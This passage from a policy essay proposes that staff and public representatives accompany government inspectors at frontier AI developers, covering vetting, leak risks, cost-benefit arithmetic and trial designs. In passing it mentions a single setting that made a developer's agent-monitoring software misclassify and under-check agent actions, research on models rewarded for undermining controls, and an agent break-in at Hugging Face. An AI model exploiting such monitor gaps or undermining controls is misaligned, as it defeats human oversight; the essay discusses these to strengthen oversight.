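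Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. If OpenAI is right, even carefully chosen employees sometimes mishandle secrets, which is a reason to be cautious about sharing secrets with representatives. If the researchers are right, OpenAI fired someone for helping with an investigation the company had requested. Either way, clear rules about what employees may tell investigators would have helped. The Mine Act forbids mine operators from punishing miners' representatives for doing their job, and representatives at AI developers would need similar protection.

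The whistleblower protections in California and the EU are a poor substitute. California's SB 53 covers reports to government authorities, but it probably doesn't cover conversations with METR, which is a private nonprofit. SB 53 also requires a specific and substantial danger, and an engineer who tells an investigator "you should look at the March logs" may only have a suspicion. The EU's protection doesn't help researchers with American contracts.

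Researchers may also keep quiet for financial reasons. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts hold shares in the companies, and recommend that lead auditors hold none in the company they audit. Miners rarely make money when an inspector overlooks a bad roof, but a researcher with valuable shares could lose money if an inspector delays a new model. Researchers can still be useful representatives, since plenty of them care more about safety than about their shares, but this conflict of interest is a reason to ask candidates what they own.

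### Who bears the risk

Miners who help an inspector may be saving their own lives, but most of the people harmed when an AI system goes wrong do not work for its developer. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. According to Goyal and colleagues, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because the law covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

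Miners know where the hazards are and have the strongest reason to want them fixed. At an AI developer, the staff have the knowledge, but most of the danger falls on the public. An employee chosen by colleagues would know which logs to request but might share the managers' wish to release the model on time. A representative of the public would have less reason to go easy on the company but might not understand the logs. The system used in mines therefore doesn't transfer directly, and there is a case for having both kinds of representative.

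It is also harder to decide who should choose a representative of the public. The NRC could draw a line about ten miles from each nuclear plant and invite any state with land inside it. There is no equivalent line for AI, because a model can harm people anywhere.

Miners are a small group whom a government might neglect, so it makes sense to give them their own representative. If AI endangers nearly everyone, the people at risk are roughly the people who elect the government, so the government's inspector arguably represents them already. But this assumes that the government wants what the public wants. A government that relies on a company's models, or hopes to beat another country in AI, may not want its inspectors to find a reason for delay. It also has little reason to worry about people abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem by letting the accusing country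 send an observer with the inspectors.

### What lay people added to care inspections

Most people who might represent the public are not AI experts. The best evidence on how non-experts perform comes from inspections of health and social care, which also depend heavily on records and conversation.

de Graaff, Stoopendaal and Leistikow (2018), in *Transforming clients into experts-by-experience*, followed the Dutch pilot in homes for older people, which had disappointing results. About 400 people volunteered and the inspectorate picked seven. They had two days of training, swore an oath as unpaid public officials, and went on 20 visits in the summer of 2017, with two of them joining two inspectors each time. They were good at getting residents to talk, usually for 15 to 30 minutes in the resident's own room. But staff told managers which residents had spoken to them, so the conversations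 were less private than they seemed.

Inspectors discounted whatever they couldn't verify, and mostly used residents' remarks to illustrate points they were already making. Part of the problem was that the inspectorate wanted people who could travel alone, hold a conversation and write a report, which excluded most residents of care homes. Only two of the seven people chosen had lived experience of such homes, and the other five had cared for someone informally. An AI regulator that chose only articulate people with some technical background might make the same mistake.

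Opinions of experts by experience in England were mixed. One member of a service users' group told Richardson and colleagues that the experts were much better at challenging professionals than at interviewing other users, who often "want to talk to a proper inspector". Others said the experts' backgrounds often had little to do with the service they were inspecting. These impressions are second-hand, because the study did not set out to interview the experts themselves.

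A different Dutch project went better. *The value of experts by experience in social domain supervision* (Kleefstra, Frederiks and colleagues, 2024) describes how sixteen people with intellectual disabilities tested whether they could get help from five local councils. They first told the inspectors what mattered to them. The inspectors rewrote their checklist to match, adding a question about whether officials checked that people had understood and removing a legal requirement that the participants did not care about. The participants then visited their councils with made-up requests for help and told the officials how it had gone. The councils began to improve their services.

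This paper is not strong evidence for accompaniment, because the inspectorate's own staff helped write it and the participants visited the councils without an inspector. But the participants were judging whether they could understand the council, which they knew better than any inspector did. Similarly, in a Norwegian study that Kok and colleagues reviewed, inspectors learned new and important facts when they met the families of patients who had died in adverse events. Parents of teenagers who use a chatbot might notice worrying things about how it talks to someone in distress. They would probably add much less to a review of how a company monitors its coding agents.

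### What a leak would cost

A representative would need some of a developer's secrets much more than others. The table ranks six kinds of secret by how much damage a full leak could do. The order is a judgement, and people could reasonably swap neighbouring rows.

| | Secret | Damage from a leak | Would a representative need to see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights | Anyone could run the model without safeguards, permanently | No |
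| 2 | Details of dangerous test results | Could help someone build a weapon | Only the conclusion and the test method |
| 3 | Unpatched weaknesses | Attackers could exploit them until the repair | Only how serious they are and when the repair is due |
| 4 | Training methods | Competitors could copy them | Sometimes |
| 5 | User data | Users lose their privacy | Samples with names removed |
| 6 | Market-moving news | Unfair trading until the announcement | Often unavoidable |

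**Model weights** are the most damaging thing to lose but the easiest to keep from a visitor. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, so nobody can memorise it. A representative without a phone or laptop could sit beside the computer running the model and still leave without the weights. Even evaluators may not need access to them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluators can use some tools for examining a model's insides through a controlled connection.

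**Dangerous test results** are riskier to show a representative, who could remember a crucial step in making a pathogen. The representative could instead be told, for example, that the model gave dangerous help in 12 of 50 trials, without reading its answers. Testers can sometimes keep their questions from the developer too. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Britain's AI Security Institute tested an Anthropic model on biology questions inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer. The test took under two hours, and was done without Anthropic seeing the questions or the institute seeing the model's weights. According to Brundage and colleagues, the technique has so far worked only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

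**Unpatched weaknesses** lose most of their value to attackers once the company fixes them. A representative could therefore learn the details after the repair. Until then, the representative would know only that a serious weakness exists and when the company has promised to fix it. That would be enough to press the company about a late repair, as a miner might about a missing guard rail.

**Training methods** rank fourth for damage but are the hardest case, because a valuable trick may fit in a sentence and the fault the inspector is looking for may be in the method itself. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo is investigating whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls. *Expanding External Access* also warns that evaluators who work for several companies could pass on know-how without meaning to. An employee representative would solve much of this problem because, like the paint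 mixers under OSHA's trade secret rule, employees who already know the method learn nothing new. An outsider would have to wait outside or make a binding promise of secrecy.

**User data** matters most when the suspected fault is in how a chatbot treats people. A representative might then need to read some conversations, but would seldom need to know whose they were. Removing names does not always conceal this, because people tell chatbots a lot about themselves. The inspector should therefore pick a few conversations and check them for identifying details before the representative reads them.

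**Market-moving news** is nearly impossible to keep from a representative, because a serious fault at a large company could move its share price. A ban on trading and an agreed publication date address most of this risk, and any damage ends when the company announces the fault.

Brundage and colleagues point out that export controls may also stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information, which would make it harder to represent people in other countries.

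Letting outsiders work on an AI developer's premises seems more feasible than it did recently. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Twenty months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would assess the company's work and have a secure on-site environment. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. The restrictions might reflect a fear of leaks or a reluctance to let outsiders look closely, and the company would probably give the same explanation in either case.

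### When attendance is worth the risk

These differences can be combined in a simple test. Letting a representative attend pays if:

added chance of finding a serious fault × loss averted > added chance of a leak × cost of the leak + running costs

Finding a fault prevents less damage, on average, than the fault could do, because many faults never cause harm and companies don't fix everything inspectors find. Suppose a fault has a 5% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and finding it leads to a repair half the time. The expected loss prevented is then 0.05 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $500 million.

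The table applies the test to four possible representatives at a single inspection. All the numbers are invented. Running costs are $0.2 million in every row.

| Who attends | Added chance of finding the fault | Expected benefit | Added chance of a leak | Cost of a leak | Expected leak cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee chosen by colleagues | 1% | $5.0m | 0.01% | $2,000m | $0.2m | $4.6m |
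| Outside specialist who sees everything | 1% | $5.0m | 0.3% | $2,000m | $6.0m | −$1.2m |
| Outside specialist kept from the worst secrets | 0.8% | $4.0m | 0.3% | $300m | $0.9m | $2.9m |
| Lay member of the public kept from the worst secrets | 0.1% | $0.5m | 0.3% | $300m | $0.9m | −$0.6m |

The employee does best here mainly because they already know the secrets, so including them adds little risk of a leak. Restricting the outside specialist's access reduces the expected benefit by $1 million and expected losses from leaks by $5.1 million, so a sensible limit on access can make a bad arrangement a good one.

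The developer would do this calculation differently. Suppose it expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage from a disaster, but for all the damage from a leak and all the running costs. Its expected benefit from the restricted specialist would be $0.4 million, against costs of $1.1 million. Even if its managers were honest about the risks, it would refuse an arrangement that leaves society as a whole $2.9 million better off. This is a reason not to leave the decision to developers.

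A very large estimate of the loss averted can make the test useless. If the estimate were ten times bigger, all four representatives would pass easily, so anyone worried enough about catastrophe can justify almost any visitor. But a leak could also lead to catastrophe, for example by helping someone steal the weights. In that case, the estimated harm from a leak should rise too. The test is most useful for finding out which number people disagree about.

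Nobody has measured how much a representative changes the chance of finding a fault, which is the most important number. The studies of union elections are compatible with a rise, a fall or no change in what programmed inspections find. At an AI developer, a representative could even lower the chance if engineers say less when one is listening. The test also leaves out any value in the public trusting the result.

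Even a representative who passes may not be the best choice. Suppose an expert appointed by the agency would add 0.9% to the chance of finding the fault, with a 0.1% chance of a $300 million leak. The net benefit would be $4 million, more than the outside specialist's but less than the employee's. If fear of dismissal made the employee hold back, reducing the added chance from 1% to 0.8%, the employee's net benefit would fall to $3.6 million and the agency's expert would be the better choice.

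## How accompaniment could work at a frontier AI developer

Suppose a developer with 2,000 employees has just released a new model. The company says the model gives little useful help with biological weapons, and an inspector is coming for two days to check the testing behind that claim. She wants to know whether the company tested the version it released, whether its report covers every test it ran, and whether anyone reads the alerts from the software that monitors the company's AI agents. A new law lets her enter the offices and lets representatives of the staff and the public accompany her.

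No AI developer has had a government inspection accompanied by an independent representative. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 describe how outsiders could examine frontier developers. They concern professional auditors and evaluators, but most of their rules on access and secrecy would also suit a representative.

### Who chooses the representatives

In a US mine, any two miners can name a representative. That threshold would be too low at a frontier AI developer, because two employees out of 2,000 could name a friend from a rival company. There are three main alternatives.

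| Who nominates | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, by secret ballot | The winner knows the records and has colleagues' trust | The winner depends on the company for wages and may own its shares |
| A public body, such as a consumer council | Someone speaks for the people most at risk | The nominee may know little about AI |
| The agency, from a pool of people it has already cleared | Someone suitable is available at short notice | The agency picks the people who watch its own inspector |

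A law could combine staff and outside representatives. Staff would elect a colleague and a deputy, and a consumer council would pick an outsider from the cleared pool. The agency would run the security checks for the pool but would have to give written reasons for rejecting anyone. Senior managers shouldn't vote in the staff ballot, or they might pick one of their own, as happened at Cyprus Empire's mine.

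For this inspection, the staff have elected an engineer who helps prepare models for release, and the council has picked a biosecurity specialist.

### Vetting, conflicts of interest and pay

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers vet outside reviewers much as they vet new employees. This vetting can take weeks, so the agency has to clear the specialist long before any inspection. The paper also cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Few of those third parties were probably inspectors, but such incidents give developers a reason to want checks.

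A specialist could also learn a developer's training method and join a competitor a month later. Charnock and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period, and point out that some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from banks they have supervised. They add that outsiders under strict enough rules could pose less risk than the developer's own staff, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. But few people know enough about frontier AI to be useful, and a long cooling-off period would deter some of them. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of developers help with an audit in a narrow technical role, but not lead it.

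Conflicts of interest can also come from funders. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage launched, has received donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage says these donors want more accountability. He may well be right, but a representative from an organisation with such donors should still disclose them.

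The engineer would keep his normal wages during the inspection, as miners do. It is harder to decide who should pay the specialist. If the developer pays, the specialist has a reason to please it, and if campaign groups pay, only the richer ones can afford to send anyone. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund started by their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. This would stop a single developer from punishing an assessor, but the industry could still let the fund run out of money. Stein and colleagues prefer a mix of public money and industry fees for public testing bodies and outside auditors, and a compulsory levy could pay for representatives in the same way.

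The cost would be small. At an invented rate of $2,000 a day, four days' work would cost $8,000. By comparison, Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more.

### How much notice to give

A company given two weeks' notice could rehearse its staff and tidy its records, but if inspectors arrive unannounced, the people who understand the records might be on holiday. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as one option, though they would rather have evaluators on site continuously. Brundage and colleagues reserve short-notice inspections of premises for the most demanding of their four levels of audit, which they don't think is feasible yet.

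A day's notice, together with an order to preserve all logs, is a reasonable compromise because nearly all the records are digital. The agency should notify the engineer and his deputy directly, at the same time as the managers, so that the managers can't delay the message. The specialist has to travel, so he or she would need to know a little earlier, under the same promise of secrecy that the NRC requires from state observers.

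At the opening meeting, the inspector explains what she has come to check and asks the representatives what she has missed. The engineer remembers that the model was trained for another week between its safety tests and its release, so he suggests requesting the list of training runs from that period.

### Rooms, records and supervised queries

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, plus anything else they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Existing voluntary standards require less access. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers access to AI systems, data and documents. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who build the systems. In the Frontier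 Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the developers themselves say that outside assessments should take place "where appropriate". Under either approach, the inspector might never meet the person who is supposed to read the alerts.

Researchers disagree about how sensitive the relevant records are. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and rated several kinds of access by how much they could help an attacker. They rated changing a model's internals as the most dangerous and seeing evaluation data and results as among the least. But Homewood and colleagues class evaluation results and system logs as highly confidential. The ratings measure different things, and Hurel and colleagues also consider accidental exposure of evaluation data a high risk. Google supported their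 work, which doesn't cover access by government regulators. Together, the two papers suggest letting representatives read most test records but not take them away.

A secure reading room would allow this, and there are many precedents. Charnock and colleagues report that the European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent lawsuits, experts read source code on a secured computer and cannot remove copies, and every session is logged. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* also describes temporary accounts that expire automatically.

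The engineer and the specialist therefore leave their phones in a locker and read the test records on company laptops with no internet connection. They can take handwritten notes, which the agency keeps. A log of the files opened on the laptops would show the company what the inspector suspects, so the agency should hold that log until it has finished its report.

Some questions can be answered without reading the records. Suppose the specialist wants to know whether the company left out unfavourable tests. The model's answers about pathogens are too dangerous to show her, so a technician runs three counts while the inspector watches. The company started 60 tests, finished 57 and reported 50, so it left out seven finished tests. The technician works for the company and could run a misleading query, so an expert appointed by the agency should check a random sample of the underlying files.

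The company may keep the specialist out of the area where staff work on training methods. The engineer then goes in without her, much as under OSHA's trade secret rule. If the material is secret from the engineer too, the agency's expert goes in with the inspector, and the inspector states in her report that no representative saw the material.

### Talking to staff

The NRC makes state observers speak to the company through NRC staff, while OSHA lets representatives ask clarifying questions. The NRC's approach keeps the inspector in control but makes it hard for observers to follow up on an answer. If a manager says that staff review all alerts, an accompanying engineer who can speak directly can immediately ask who was on duty last Sunday night. An inspector relaying questions might not see why that question matters.

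Private interviews need different rules. Homewood and colleagues give reasons employees might hold back from a reviewer, including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements, a shared financial interest in a model's release and a belief that nothing will change. They recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear explanation of what employees' confidentiality agreements allow them to say.

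The inspector should therefore interview staff alone unless they ask for a representative. On the second morning, an analyst from the night shift tells her that he and his colleagues often close hundreds of alerts at once. He wouldn't have said so in front of the engineer, who has lunch with his manager.

Representatives may also talk informally with employees during an inspection. Homewood and colleagues treat casual conversation as a legitimate source of information, but Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may tell visitors things they have never raised with management. The inspector will welcome such disclosures, though the developer probably won't. A fair rule would let representatives share what they hear only with the inspector until the report is published.

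### When the company refuses

On the second afternoon, the inspector asks for the full log of alerts. The company refuses, saying that the log describes unfixed security weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues recommend rapid independent mediation for such disputes. If a company has no adequate reason for refusing, they would have auditors draw an adverse inference, which means counting the missing evidence against the company, much as financial auditors already do.

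Mediation is unlikely to finish within a two-day visit. The inspector could seal a copy of the log and leave it on the premises until an adjudicator decides, ideally within a week. She would record in her report what she asked for, who refused and why, what the company offered instead, and whether that was enough. A recorded refusal is the main sanction in a chemical weapons inspection, but a national regulator could also impose a fine.

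If the company shows the log to the inspector but not to the specialist, the inspector has little reason to draw an adverse inference, because she has seen the evidence, but she should still record the refusal. One refusal may be sensible, but a company that keeps representatives away from the alerts at every inspection is probably using secrecy as an excuse to avoid the representatives' scrutiny.

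### The report and the right to dissent

The inspector concludes that the company left out seven tests and that its staff don't properly review alerts at night. She considers the extra week of training minor. The engineer disagrees, because he thinks that kind of training could have changed how the model answers questions about pathogens.

The engineer could tell the inspector privately, but the inspector could ignore him. A better option is to let him attach a short dissent to the report, with a written reply from the inspector. Brundage and colleagues suggest including a company's objections in the final record of an audit where appropriate, so that readers can see how the auditors dealt with them. It would be odd to give the company this right and deny it to the people the inspection is meant to protect. A representative might use a dissent to gain leverage in a pay dispute, so dissents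 should be limited to the matters the inspector came to check.

The proposals differ on how much to publish. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a summary. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluators would say whether the missing passages affect the conclusions. The same rule would suit a dissent by the engineer, because a broader right to edit could let the company remove the disagreement along with the secrets.

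### Penalties for leaks and for retaliation

A representative should promise to protect a specific list of secrets, such as model weights, dangerous test results and unpatched weaknesses. Penalties could range from removal from the pool for a careless remark to prosecution for deliberately passing on something dangerous. After publication, the engineer must be free to tell his colleagues what the inspector found. No promise of secrecy should stop either representative from reporting a danger to the authorities.

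Secrets can also get out through the courts. Charnock and colleagues mention that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A lawyer suing the developer might demand the specialist's notes in the same way, so the law should specify in advance who can obtain them.

After the inspection, the engineer goes back to working for managers he has just embarrassed. If the company dismisses or demotes him within a year, the law could presume retaliation unless the company proves otherwise. He should also be able to recover any shares he loses, which may be worth more than his salary. A $100 fine like Benjamin Coal's would not deter a frontier developer, so the penalty has to be much larger. If representatives risk prison for a leak while companies risk only a small fine for retaliation, few employees will stand for election.

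### Two rival designs

The agency could bring only its own appointed experts and no representatives, or it could open a confidential channel for staff to contact the inspector. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each design would handle four problems.

| Problem | Appointed experts alone | Confidential staff channel | Accompanying representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company tested an earlier version than it released | Would probably find it if they compare the versions | Would reveal it if someone speaks up | The engineer would probably know |
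| Night staff close alerts unread | Might notice it in the log | Well suited to this | Might help staff to talk, or put them off |
| A fault that no employee has noticed | Best chance, given enough time | No help | Unlikely to find it in two days |
| The inspector skips a tedious log | Might object, but work for the same agency | No help unless staff find out | Best chance |

METR's work at Anthropic is good evidence for using experts. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's employee found that changing a single setting made the company's monitoring software misclassify what its AI agents were doing and become much less likely to check them. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the flaw, so no employee could have reported it, and a representative on a two-day visit would probably have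 missed it.

Stein and colleagues also favour direct involvement by public bodies where information is sensitive and mistakes could harm outsiders. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. They warn that many government-appointed auditors in other industries have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting work. So experts are not necessarily more independent than representatives.

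A staff channel is the cheapest of the three designs. It works all year and protects people's identities, and because it lets no visitor into the building, it adds little risk of leaks to the break-even test. Brundage and colleagues include protected whistleblowing among the safeguards they want at the highest levels of audit. But as with whistleblowing generally, someone must first recognise the fault, and the inspector must then make sense of a brief tip.

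The designs work better together than the table suggests. If the analyst had sent an anonymous message about the alerts, the inspector would have known what to ask for, and the engineer could have explained the log. But when an inspector seems to know exactly where to look, managers may blame the engineer for a tip that someone else sent.

### Why an ordinary trial would take too long

The obvious way to find out whether representatives help is to send them on some inspections, chosen at random, and count the findings. Suppose inspectors make four findings per inspection on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varies) of four, and we hope a representative will add one. The usual formula is:

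inspections per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ hoped-for rise)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if representatives make no difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With these numbers, the trial needs about 250 inspections in each group. The table assumes six developers are each inspected four times a year, the same rate as underground mines.

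| Hoped-for rise in findings | Inspections in each group | Length of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 21 years |
| 2 | 63 | 5 years |
| 4 | 16 | 16 months |

A trial could therefore detect the effect of representatives if they doubled the number of findings, but not if they increased it by a quarter. Researchers could improve the trial by alternating accompanied and unaccompanied inspections at each developer, so that lasting differences between companies don't affect the comparison. If those differences caused half the variance, detecting an increase of one finding would still take more than ten years, and AI systems and the methods for testing them would have changed greatly by then.

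Even a completed trial would not settle the matter, because the number of findings, like the number of citations, can fall when detection improves.

### Planting faults in test records

Researchers can avoid both problems by planting faults themselves. They would copy a developer's old test records, remove the dangerous answers and add ten faults. These might include a score from the wrong version of the model, a batch of bad results left out of an average, and a setting like the one METR found at Anthropic. They would then seal the list of faults and randomly assign inspectors to search the records either alone or with a representative.

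Since the researchers know there are ten faults, they can measure the share each team finds. Suppose inspectors find 40% alone and 55% with a representative, and that their underlying ability varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About 25 teams in each group would be enough to detect the difference. If each inspector searched two sets of records, one alone and one accompanied, about 20 inspectors might be enough. The test could take a few weeks.

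A third group of inspectors should bring an appointed expert instead of a representative, because two people will probably find more than one person would, whoever the second is. But if experts raised the share to 50% and representatives raised it to 55%, detecting that difference would take more than 200 teams in each group. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. The test could therefore show whether bringing a representative is better than bringing nobody, but probably not whether it is slightly better than bringing an expert.

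The details could easily bias the result. If the developer's engineers invent the faults, they may choose the kind that engineers notice, so copying faults from past incidents would be better. The people who judge the answers should not know which teams had a representative. They should also count false alarms, since a team that calls everything suspicious will find all ten faults. The researchers must never plant faults in live records, because someone at the company might rely on a false result.

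The test would mainly measure what representatives know. Participants would know there were faults to find, and nobody's job would be at risk, so the test would show little about whether a representative makes sure a tired inspector does the job properly. Researchers could test employees' candour separately by telling some of them about a planted fault and holding mock interviews with and without a representative in the room. Even then, the employees would have less to fear than in a real inspection.

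Real inspections could provide a further check. Brundage and colleagues suggest judging the quality of an audit by having a separate auditor repeat it with the same access. Suppose two teams independently search the same records at a developer. The accompanied team finds 12 faults, the unaccompanied team finds 8, and 6 are on both lists. A standard method estimates the total as 12 × 8 ÷ 6, or 16 faults, so the teams found 75% and 50% of them. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy faults. But because they searched the same records, the accompanied team found 1.5 times as many faults as the other team whatever the true total is. Repeating this at several developers would show whether the difference was due to chance.
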